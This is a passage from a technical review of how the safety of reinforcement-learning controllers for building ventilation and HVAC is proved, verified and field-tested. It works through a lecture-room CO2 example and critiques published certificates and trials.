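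Zhao and colleagues tested the method in four simulations with a unicycle, a line of cars and two flying vehicles. In the three tasks with predefined barrier functions, it earned more reward than the other methods and ended with zero or almost zero safety violations. They also describe states in which moving closer to the goal would cause a violation, so no action meets both conditions. Similar conflicts occur in ventilation, where more outdoor air on a hot day moves CO2 towards its target but temperature away from its own. A single V for both quantities would have to allow one deviation to grow temporarily as long as the weighted total falls.

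### How far the proofs have scaled

| Work | Simulated system | State variables | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Region of attraction, with a relaxed error estimate |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | Linear system; pendulum | 2 each | Eventual stay in a large set, with probability 1 |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Agent in nine rooms | 2 | Lower bounds on the probability of each leg |
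| Osinenko and colleagues | Wheeled robot | 3 | Stability inherited from the fallback |
| Zhao and colleagues | Vehicles and drones | 3 to 10 | Good test results, no proof for the trained network |

The systems with more state variables have weaker guarantees. Both tests by Ansaripour and colleagues used a grid with about 2,000 cells along each side, or four million in all. Adding a third variable at the same resolution would require eight billion cells, and if computing time grew in proportion, a one-hour computation would take almost three months.

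Network size matters less. Ansaripour and colleagues certified networks with 256 hidden units, and the computation their method needs grows only linearly with network size. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* calls theoretical guarantees intractable for networks with 100 or more hidden units, but that passage is about whether learning converges, which is a harder problem than verifying a finished policy.

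The 2025 review lists 27 methods that combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning, most of them tested on pendulums, robots, vehicles and standard simulation tasks. Many only penalize violations of the Lyapunov condition in the training loss or reward, which does not prove that the condition holds for states outside the sample. The review lists unmodelled dynamics, sensor noise and incomplete measurements as open problems, and all three occur in ventilation.

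None of the 27 systems is a ventilation system. The closest is a 2023 data-centre cooling controller by Cao and colleagues. According to the review, it is a projection filter that uses a Lyapunov condition to define the safe actions, so any guarantee would cover the filter, not the learned policy. Huo and colleagues also have a stability result for cooling, a proof that their simulated house converges to a steady state.

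Ventilation may still be easier to certify than one would expect from these figures, because an engineer can choose the structure of the controller. Fixing each zone's share of the air reduces the search for an invariant set to one check per zone, and it does the same for stability if little air moves between zones. Each stability check involves one variable (or two, with a step of delay) and must show that the policy's airflow stays within a band like the one for the lecture room, for every number of people in the stated range. If a zone's policy also uses readings from other zones' sensors, the check must cover every value those readings can take.

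## Checking a finished network

The stability proof for the lecture room depends on whether the network's airflow stays inside a permitted band at every CO2 reading. Testing a few thousand readings cannot prove this, because the output could leave the band between two of them. An engineer can instead calculate which outputs are possible across whole ranges of readings, bound how much the output can change between tested points, or test random runs and state a confidence level.

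In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) uses the term "offline verification" for checking a policy in all admissible states before use. A safety filter checks only the current state, at every step. Krasowski considers offline verification infeasible for many autonomous vehicles because they can encounter too many situations, and adds that every policy update requires a new check. Offline verification suits a ventilation policy better if the developer trains the policy once and then freezes it.

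### Following a range of readings

Take the lecture room with 75 people and the stable policy that supplies 2.69 + 0.02(C − 1,000) ACH. With the fans' limits of 0 and 10 ACH included, it is a neural network with two hidden units:

a = ReLU(0.02C − 17.31) − ReLU(0.02C − 27.31)

If the reading is between 950 and 1,050 ppm, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every reading possible five minutes later. The simplest version uses intervals. With airflow between 1.69 and 3.69 ACH, the straight-line estimate C + (1,562 − a(C − 420))/12 gives a range of 886 to 1,106 ppm. A second step widens the range to 742 to 1,219 ppm, so the calculation cannot rule out a violation within ten minutes.

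According to the same estimate, the actual range after one step is only 986 to 1,006 ppm. The interval calculation gives a much wider range because it treats the reading and the airflow as independent. For example, it includes a room at 1,050 ppm with 1.69 ACH, although the policy sets 3.69 ACH at that reading.

A zonotope preserves the connection. Write the reading as 1,000 + 50β, where β is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The airflow is then 2.69 + β, with the same β, and

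a(C − 420) = 1,560 + 714.5β + 50β²

Replacing 50β² with its range, 25 ± 25, gives a next reading of 998 − 9.5β ± 2.1, or 986 to 1,010 ppm. This lies inside the original range of 950 to 1,050 ppm, so the same argument applies at every later step and the room never leaves that range. The room still stays in that range if attendance varies between 65 and 85, because this shifts each reading by at most another 17 ppm.

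Splitting the range into ten pieces of 10 ppm each also tightens the bound, giving 976 to 1,016 ppm with plain intervals. But ten pieces for each of seven zones would make ten million combinations, so verification tools split only where the first bound is too loose. Computer scientists call this branch and bound.

### What current tools can prove

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on twelve standard problems, each with a trained network and a known plant model. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the proofs cover 10 to 50 steps. In four of the problems, the requirement does not hold. The table gives times on the other eight for the new tool, CLIPPER, and its closest competitor, CORA.

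| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER, s | CORA, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 (an oscillator) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
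| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

None of the six tools solved the last two problems. A system may still be safe when the result is inconclusive, because the computed set is larger than the true one and may reach the forbidden region even if the system does not. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the docking problem has only four.

These proofs cover a fixed number of steps. Fifty steps of five minutes would cover about four hours of a lecture room's day. For a proof to hold indefinitely, the computed set must return inside an earlier one, as it did in the lecture room. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) shows that a supermartingale certificate can also cover unlimited time for a fixed policy under random disturbances.

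The plant models in the comparison use the same straight-line estimate as the lecture-room calculation. Starting from 1,050 ppm, the estimate gives 986 ppm after five minutes, while the exact solution gives 995 ppm. The exact range is narrower here, so the conclusion still holds, but in general a proof has to include a bound on the estimate's error.

Checking the network without the plant is easier, and Akinwande and colleagues note that tools for this already handle large networks by computing many bounds in parallel on graphics processors. One such tool is NNV, an entrant in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Working layer by layer, it computes either the exact set of outputs or a larger set that is quicker to find. If a requirement fails, the exact method can find every input that causes the failure, though it can become very slow as networks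 grow. For ventilation, these inputs could be all the readings at which the airflow leaves its permitted band. Setting such a band for each zone would avoid having to verify the network and the plant together.

The building's computer must also calculate as the proof assumes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that verifiers bound a network's output at full precision, whereas real hardware rounds its results and may perform operations in a different order. They built networks that detect and exploit such hardware features, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. An ordinary trained policy is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, so a small margin for rounding may be enough, but that would be a poor assumption for a network from an untrusted supplier.

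### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Unlike standard training, the method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) takes into account how hard the network will be to check. It replaces each observed state with a zonotope of all the states that a sensor error of up to ε could produce, and passes the whole set through the policy network. The training objective combines the reward with a penalty on the logarithm of the output set's width. In one version, the critic also processes sets.

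Tests of the method used simulated drones, a pendulum and a navigation task with an obstacle. These systems had two to six state variables, and the networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Reachability analysis gave a lower bound on the reward that each policy would earn under the worst sensor errors. With set-based training, policies could be verified for errors up to nine times larger than with the other methods. Policies trained against simulated attacks resisted those attacks, but their proved lower bounds were no better than those of policies from standard training.

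The time needed to verify the navigation policy also fell.

| Verification tool | Standard training, s | Set-based training, s |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 | 1.99 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 | 20.65 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.49 |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903.24 |

Ten training episodes for the simplest drone took 2.8 seconds instead of 1.6, or 7.9 seconds when the critic also used sets. For a simulated hopping robot, the time rose from 45 to 344 seconds. No available tool could verify the resulting network, so Wendl and colleagues could only show that the robot withstood random errors and one kind of attack better than robots trained in other ways.

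Robust policies were also more cautious. The drone that tolerated the largest errors took longer to reach its goal. In ventilation, a heavy penalty on the width of the output could produce a policy that hardly responds to CO2. A constant 2.69 ACH is easy to verify and unaffected by sensor errors, but with 150 people the room would settle at 1,581 ppm, compared with 1,096 ppm under the policy that responds to the reading.

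Wendl and colleagues state that their method does not make every policy robust, so each policy still needs verification. They add that the proof covers only the assumed model, and suggest choosing a model whose computed sets contain all measurements from the real system, though past data may not include the worst disturbance.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in input. For the two-unit lecture-room policy it is 0.02 ACH per ppm. An engineer who wants to prove that the policy supplies at least 2.0 ACH at every reading from 1,100 to 1,200 ppm can test it every 10 ppm. Every reading in that range is within 5 ppm of a tested one, so its output is within 0.1 ACH of a tested output. If every tested output is at least 2.1 ACH, the policy supplies at least 2.0 ACH across the whole range.

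The quickest way to bound the constant is to multiply the largest stretching factor of each layer. For this policy the factors are 0.02√2 and √2, which gives 0.04, twice the true value. The policy is provably stable only for gains below 0.037, so this bound is too loose to prove stability, even though the true value is within the limit. The product is too high because it does not account for the second unit always subtracting from the first. LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming (a type of convex optimisation), analyses the layers together, using the fact that the slope of a ReLU unit always lies between 0 and 1. Its result is also a proven upper bound, but usually a tighter one.

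An engineer can extend the check to the room by adding the size of the room's effect to the size of the policy's. Between 950 and 1,050 ppm, an extra 1 ppm now raises the next reading by up to 0.86 ppm if the airflow stays the same. The policy's response changes the next reading by up to 1.05 ppm. The sum is 1.91 ppm, but the actual change is never more than 0.36 ppm because the extra air removes CO2. This method counts the policy's correction as if it added to the rise, so it favours policies that respond weakly.

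### A certificate for eight zones

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention formal verification in their HVAC review as a proposal from power grid research. In August 2026, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues applied a version of it to temperature control in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. They simulated eight houses at a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, as eight zones with a total floor area of 256 square metres and one shared outdoor unit. Every ten minutes, a policy with two hidden layers of 128 units takes 84 input values and chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The temperature should stay between 20 and 26 °C.

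The certificate uses a set of recorded states and the temperatures that followed them ten minutes later. If every possible state lies close to a recorded one, the Lipschitz constants limit how far the next temperatures can differ from the recorded ones. This limit is the buffer r. If every recorded next temperature is also inside the comfort band by at least r, then the next temperature from any safe state is inside the band, and the set of safe states is robustly invariant.

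The buffer has four parts, each a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the distance to the nearest recorded state. The contributions in the table are recomputed from the published constants.

| Source of difference | Constant | Distance | Contribution, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 | 0.370 |
| Other state variables | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.276 |
| Response of the policy | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 |
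| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016 |

They add up to 0.994 °C. The paper reports 0.997 °C, and rounding of the published constants explains the difference. Subtracting 0.997 °C from half the width of the comfort band, 3 °C, gives the reported safety margin of 2.003 °C.

The margin of 2.003 °C is half the width of the range, about 21.0 to 25.0 °C, in which all the recorded next temperatures must lie for the theorem to apply. It does not measure how far the rooms stay from their limits, and its calculation does not directly use any measured room temperature.

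The paper's main results also come from a different policy than the certified one. That policy, trained with PPO, used 8,126 kWh a year, 2.4% less than a rule-based controller. At least one zone was outside the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% under the rule-based controller. For the certificate, Ziadi and colleagues retrained the policy with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, because policies that put more weight on energy respond more sharply and are harder to certify. They do not report the retrained policy's energy use, so the effect of certification on energy use is unknown.

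#### Distances between samples

The most serious problem is how they measure the distance to the nearest recorded state. They find the distance from each recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbour and take the largest of these distances as a radius. They then wrongly conclude that every state must lie within this radius of a recorded one. For example, if the recorded values are 0, 0.1, 5 and 5.1, each has a neighbour 0.1 away, so the radius is 0.1. But a state at 2.5 is 2.4 away from the nearest recorded value, 24 times the radius. Recording every state twice would reduce the radius to zero without covering anything new.

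Full coverage at this resolution is infeasible. Covering the eight zone temperatures alone to within 0.0107 °C would take about 281 values per zone, or 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations, whereas a simulated year has only 52,560 time steps.

The published distances have two further problems. The distance for the full state, 0.00296, is smaller than the distance for the temperatures, 0.0107, even though the full state includes the temperatures. This is possible only if the two distances use different scales, and the paper does not explain the scaling. The method also finds the nearest sample separately for each group of variables, but the theorem requires a single sample that is close in all of them. For example, a hot afternoon with few people could match one sample in temperature and another in occupancy.

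#### Estimated constants and recorded temperatures

LipSDP gives a proven upper bound of 8.298 on the policy's Lipschitz constant, 58% below the 19.767 obtained by multiplying layer factors. The other constants describe the simulated building, and Ziadi and colleagues estimate them as the largest ratios found between pairs of similar recorded states. An untested pair could have a larger ratio, so these estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. The estimate of 34.616 also seems implausible, because it would allow a temperature difference of 0.01 °C to grow to 0.35 °C in ten minutes, whereas a building's thermal mass normally evens out such differences. The recorded pairs probably also differed in ways other than temperature.

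The theorem requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21.0 and 25.0 °C, but as evidence the paper states that all zones remained between 20 and 26 °C throughout the year. This doesn't show that the requirement was met, because a zone could have been at 20.5 °C.

Even recorded temperatures between 21.0 and 25.0 °C would not solve the problem if they came from one continuous run. The safe set includes a zone at 20.0 °C, so the data must include a state very close to that one, followed ten minutes later by a temperature of at least 21.0 °C. A run that stays between 21.0 and 25.0 °C has no such state after its starting point.

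Ziadi and colleagues write that the certificate's validity depends on how accurate the estimated constants are and which operating conditions they cover. They acknowledge that their equipment model is idealised and that occupancy follows a fixed schedule, and they plan to test the method in real buildings. Apart from these limits, the errors in the coverage argument mean that the published certificate does not prove that the policy keeps even the simulated building within its comfort band. The simulation is still evidence that a policy trained mainly for comfort can keep temperatures between 20 and 26 °C for a year of typical weather.

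### Testing random runs

Statistical verification gives up certainty in exchange for a much simpler calculation, the one behind the earlier example of 300 clean days. Suppose a policy violates the limit on more than a share ε of simulated days. The chance that N independent days all pass is then less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to an accepted error probability δ gives

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

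With ε and δ both at 1%, N is 459 days. If all 459 test days pass, the developer can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such days contain a violation. If one test day is allowed to contain a violation, N rises to 662. Showing with the same confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million test days without a violation.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of zones. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar property to check certificates at randomly sampled states. This leaves a small chance of violation but allows the method to handle systems with many state variables.

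Each test sample must be a whole run. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a study of power grids, assigns one score to each run because overlapping parts of a run are not independent samples. For the lecture room, 459 five-minute steps would cover less than five days of testing.

The test days must also be independent of the policy, as *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) requires, so a developer cannot reuse the days used to tune it. The paper's confidence level means that if someone repeated the whole validation many times, the stated bound would hold in at least that share of cases.

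In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build such tests into training. They use an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network and moves towards those that score well. When a test finds a violation, the program adds that case to the training set, improves the policy and restarts the test with new random cases. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the range of starting states.

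Curcio and colleagues tested policies for a pole balanced on a cart and a drone with 12 state variables. With ε and δ at 1%, their final policies passed the test over regions larger than those covered by a conventional Lyapunov proof, by a factor of 6 for the cart and 224 for the drone. Four policies trained with versions of SAC failed. In the smaller regions, they violated limits in 2.6 to 13.7% of cases on the cart and 5.3 to 47.6% on the drone. Curcio and colleagues report 0% for their own policies because the test found no violations, but the guaranteed bound is 1%.

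Repeated testing weakens the confidence level unless the developer allows for it. A policy just over the 1% limit has almost a 1% chance of passing a 459-day test by luck. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. Requiring 757 clean days for each policy keeps that chance below 1%.

The guarantee also applies only to the simulator and the range of cases tested. The two drone policies from the first stage of training passed the test for their smaller region, but neither completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The drones may have left the tested region, or the two simulators may have behaved differently.

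Changing the controller after the test has a similar effect. In the power-grid study, the calibration runs used the controller before its safety margin was added. The margin changes the controller's actions, so the study states that its assumption holds only approximately and checks the result with further runs. A ventilation policy should therefore be tested with its safety filter on.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

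A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a policy that is easier to inspect. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, trained a model of a building, used it to plan heating and cooling, and fitted a decision tree to the planner's choices. Each path through a decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the room is below 20 °C, and ends at a leaf with a fixed setpoint. The trees had 599 leaves for a simulated building in Pittsburgh and 1,646 for the same building in Tucson.

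An and colleagues required the setpoint to be above the room temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. A program worked out which inputs lead to each leaf of the decision tree and checked that leaf's setpoint. In Tucson, it found 88 leaves that broke the rule for cold rooms and changed their setpoints to the middle of the comfort range. In a simulated January, the trees saved 150 and 72 kWh compared with the building's default controller, more than an earlier learning method.

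This check proves only that the controller pushes the temperature in the right direction. The algorithm as printed also appears to check a leaf only if all its inputs lie outside the comfort range, which would miss a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C. It should check every leaf that includes an uncomfortable temperature.

An and colleagues used random samples and a learned model to estimate the probability that a room starting within the comfort range is still within it one 15-minute step later. Their estimates were 94.6% and 95.1%, with no confidence level. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking a longer period, but a room that leaves the range after three steps would pass a one-step check at the start. If each step were independently safe with a probability of 94.6%, a room would stay within the range for an eight-hour day only 17% of the time. Real steps are not independent,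 so the true figure could be quite different.

In the lecture room, a tree could have a complete safety proof for up to 75 people. If C is the highest reading that leads to a leaf, the leaf must supply at least

(1,562 − 12(1,200 − C))/(C − 420) ACH

This is the airflow that keeps the next reading at or below 1,200 ppm. It rises with C, so checking the top of each leaf's range is enough. A tree with 1,646 leaves would need one calculation per leaf, which a computer can finish almost instantly. The proof still assumes well-mixed air, an accurate sensor and fans that respond immediately.

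### Questions to ask about a certificate

- Does the certificate apply to the exact network that will run in the building, with its safety filter and numerical precision, or to an earlier or retrained version? What are the energy use and violation rate of that same version?
- Which quantity does it limit, and where is the sensor? A proof about temperature does not cover CO2.
- Which starting states, occupancy levels, weather and equipment delays does it cover, and for how long?
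- Which numbers are proven bounds, and which are estimates from data? If the argument relies on samples, what shows that every possible state is close enough to one?
- Do the published results meet every condition of the theorem, including any reduced limits?
- If the result is a probability, does it refer to a step or a whole day? How many independent runs support it, at what confidence level, and how many versions did the developer test before one passed?
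- Can another engineer repeat the calculation from the published model, network and data?
- How will the building detect that conditions have left the certified range, and which controller will take over?

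## Testing in occupied buildings and on hospital ventilators

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, however rare, but it cannot establish that a particular building meets them. A field trial can expose a wrong assumption because it uses the real fans, sensors and occupants. If the lecture room's CO2 sensor reads 50 ppm low, the proof doesn't reveal the error, but a second sensor will on the first day of a trial. However, a trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. If 150 people attend one lecture a year, a month-long trial will probably miss that lecture, while a proof can include it.

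### What a trial without violations implies

The calculation for simulated test days also applies to a field trial, which usually has far fewer days. After n independent days without a violation, the formula simplifies at 95% confidence to an upper bound on p, the share of days with a violation, as long as that share is small:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a policy runs for n days without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a violation is about 3/n. After 30 clean days the bound is 10%, so the policy might still break the limit on three days a month. Showing that at most one day in 20 has a violation takes 60 clean days. Showing at most one in 100 takes ten months, and one in 1,000 takes more than eight years. If violations occur during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one day with a violation, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

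Counting control steps instead of days makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a policy keeps the lecture room within its limit on 99 days in 100 and exceeds it for all 96 five-minute steps on the remaining day. It violates the limit in 1% of steps, but a 30-day trial has a 74% chance of seeing no violation. Applying the rule of three to those 2,880 steps without a violation would give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. The rule fails because it assumes the steps are independent, but successive steps share the same audience, weather and equipment faults.

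Days can depend on one another as well. If the room follows a weekly timetable, a cautious engineer would count weeks rather than days, and four weeks without a violation only show that fewer than about 53% of weeks contain one. (This figure uses the exact formula because 3/n is too high for so few trials.) A trial in February also gives no data on July.

An engineer can learn more from a short trial by creating difficult conditions deliberately. In their test of underfloor ventilation, Meyer and colleagues switched lamps and opened doors on a schedule that included the extremes. In the lecture room, releasing about 2.5 kg of CO2 an hour while the room is empty would imitate the breath of 75 people. The engineer could then delay a fan or disconnect a sensor without exposing anyone to the result.

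The trial should also measure how close each assumption came to failing. The proof for 75 people assumes that CO2 rises by at most 130 ppm in five minutes with the fans off. If the largest measured rise is 128 ppm, the assumption has almost no margin, even if the room's CO2 never exceeded its limit.

### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the two live cooling trials mentioned earlier. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the learned controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. It had no simulator to train in, so it learned from the plants' records and was retrained every day.

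Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and the plant's conventional rules running on alternate days. The team excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had retuned the conventional rules before the trials, which made them a demanding baseline.

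The controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee only the limits on commands. For the readings, it relied on predictions from ten neural networks plus a margin, and it met those limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some of the violations occurred because the team had set limits too tight for either controller to meet, and the building managers accepted small violations. The learned controller ran on alternate days for three months, or about 45 days at each site. Even if there had been no violations, the upper bound on the share of days with a violation would have been more than 6%.

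Alternating days makes the energy comparison fairer but limits the safety evidence. The learned controller never ran for two days in a row, so a problem that builds up over several days, such as moisture in a building's materials, might not have appeared. The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high loads, when a plant also has the least spare capacity to correct a mistake. Luo and colleagues attribute the smaller savings to equipment running near its capacity.

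The trials exposed problems that a proof based on the original specification would have missed. Some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Early versions of the neural networks predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, without using the proposed commands, because the old rules had rarely varied those commands. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests that changed one command and checked whether the prediction changed as expected.

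Sensors drifted too. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, but it is only useful if the main sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is right instead, the water was 2 °F above the limit even though the main sensor showed it within the limit.

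### Learning from a building's own records

Batch reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on past records and discourages actions that rarely occur in them. Liu, Balaji and colleagues (2022), in *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning*, tested four such methods in offices and laboratories on three floors of a real building. The policies set each room's temperature setpoint and supply airflow every nine minutes. This is one of the few field trials in which a learned policy controlled airflow, but neither the state nor the reward included CO2.

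Each method ran in three rooms for 1,000 steps, or just over six days, in autumn 2021. The baseline was the building's conventional control during five past weeks with similar outdoor temperatures. The comfort index runs from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot), and the table gives its average distance from zero. Values within 0.5 of zero count as comfortable.

| Controller | Energy, baseline = 1 | Average discomfort |
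|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 1 | 0.163 |
| BCM, the new method | 0.833 | 0.31 |
| BCQ | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| PQL | 1.097 | 0.613 |
| BEAR | 1.813 | 0.617 |

The new method cut energy use by 16.7% and almost doubled the average discomfort, though the average stayed within the comfortable range. The two worst methods used more energy than the old rules and left conditions uncomfortable on average. Those two had scored best in a simulator built from the same building's data, so a developer choosing by simulation would have installed one of them.

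The comfort figures are also less certain than they look, because a model trained on a public data set predicted the comfort index from room conditions, and nobody asked the occupants how they felt. The model's mean squared error of 1.147 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.07, twice the distance from the middle of the comfort range to its edge, although some of the error reflects differences between people.

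"Safe" in the study's title means that the policy stays close to what the building did before. This avoids random experiments on occupants, but it does not set limits on temperature or air quality, and it offers little protection in a room unlike those in the records. When Liu and colleagues tried the policy in rooms without past data, it failed to compensate for daily changes in outdoor temperature. Under the rule of three, 1,000 steps without a violation would suggest a violation rate below 0.3%. Six days without a violation give an upper bound of about 39% of days.

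### A month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) compares the two methods in a 208-square-metre house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. Both controllers sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The learned controller began by imitating the thermostat's past behaviour, then updated its priorities and its model of the house every night. It ran in January and February 2025, but the MPC and baseline data came from the winter of 2022–23, so the household's habits may have changed in between.

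| | Thermostat alone | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving (95% interval), % | reference | 18.1 (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9 (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Saving after allowing for indoor temperature, % | reference | 11.3 (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0 (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature, °C | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people, % | 7.3 | 9.9 | 13.5 |

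More than half of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference between the learned controller and MPC. MPC also adjusted its penalty for discomfort twice a day, while the learned controller's reward used a fixed penalty. Liebeskind and colleagues note that such comparisons combine the effect of the method with the effect of how it treats comfort.

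The occupants could report discomfort at any time, and did so three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house was cold, and the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort. The other two came in mid-February, when both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time of day. A controller proven to hold 18 °C would have received the same complaints, because the specification was wrong. Counting each report as one bad day in a 30-day trial gives a rate of 10%, with an upper bound of about 24%.

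A safety layer rejected setpoints below 17 °C from either controller. Mulayim and colleagues write that this kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures whatever the policy did. However, the layer guarantees only the setpoint, and the room can be colder than that. On a cold day shown as typical, the house was generally 1 to 2 °C below the occupants' preferences, which at night would mean 16 to 17 °C. Guaranteeing the room temperature would also require knowing the heat pump's capacity, the rate of heat loss and the lowest outdoor temperature.

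Although the controller saved energy, its learned model could not have supported such a proof. During the month, the model's estimate of the sun's heating effect became negative, as if sunshine cooled the rooms.

Failures of outside software and sensors interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Adaptive controllers are especially vulnerable to such failures because they learn from the log. If a command is logged as carried out but never reaches the thermostat, the model learns at its next update that the command had no effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a step for learning. The same check would help any safety filter, since its proof depends on the equipment receiving the corrected action.

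### How savings and safety can mislead in part of a building

Field evidence of this kind is scarce. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers on homes and commercial buildings and recommended better experimental protocols and fuller reporting of costs, labour and context. For reinforcement learning in homes, Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 earlier days of testing across four studies. Even if all 43 days had been in one house with one policy and no violations, the upper bound on the share of days with violations would be 7%.

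Many trials also cover only part of a building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reports that only 34 of the 80 commercial studies in that review controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings.

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose a controller lowers one room's temperature by ΔT in winter while the rest of the building stays at the same temperature as before. Let α₁₀ be the heat that flows from the room to the outdoors per degree of difference, and α₁₂ the heat that flows between the room and its neighbours per degree. The room's own heating falls by (α₁₀ + α₁₂)ΔT, but the neighbours' heating rises by α₁₂ΔT. The building therefore saves only α₁₀ΔT, and the saving measured in the room alone is 1 + α₁₂/α₁₀ times the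 building's saving. The calculation assumes that temperatures are steady and that heat costs the same everywhere.

In a simulated example with α₁₀ = 45 and α₁₂ = 90 watts per °C, the cost of heating one room for five cold days appeared to fall by $1.83, but the cost for the whole building fell by only $0.62. For a room with no outside walls, α₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real. The batch-learning trial could have the same error because it controlled individual rooms in a larger building.

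Air moving between rooms could distort a ventilation trial in the same way, and this would affect safety too. Suppose the lecture room has 75 people and exchanges 0.5 ACH of air with a corridor at 600 ppm. Holding 1,200 ppm then takes (1,562 − 0.5 × 600)/780, or about 1.62 ACH of outdoor air, instead of 2.0. The trial would show a 19% saving and no violations. If the owner then used the same airflow in identical full rooms throughout the building, and the corridor air became as stale as the air in the rooms, the rooms would settle at 1,384 ppm. A trial in one room should therefore measure the air that enters from neighbouring spaces, or keep the doors closed.

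### Which safeguards had a proof

The three trials used safeguards of very different strength.

| Trial | Safeguard | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants | Limits on commands | Every command meets the limits, by construction |
| Cooling plants | Predicted readings plus a margin | Compliance only if the prediction and margin are right |
| Cooling plants | Return to conventional rules | No proved limit; the rules also caused violations |
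| Offices and laboratories | Actions close to past data | No limit on temperature or air quality |
| House | Setpoint of at least 17 °C | The setpoint, not the room temperature |
| House | Limits on heating power | The planned power; the thermostat's own control ran the heat pump |
| House | Starting from imitation | No limit; the first complaint came on day two |

The guarantees in the three trials cover commands, which a computer can check before sending them. None of the trials had a theorem about the conditions people in the building would experience.

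The fallback at the cooling plants is nevertheless a good model for ventilation. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if the learned controller produced no command. Staff on either side could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and only an operator could turn it back on. For the lecture room, an engineer could strengthen this design by returning control before a reading crosses its limit and choosing a fallback with its own proof, such as full airflow for up to a stated number of people.

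### Choosing settings on a hospital ventilator

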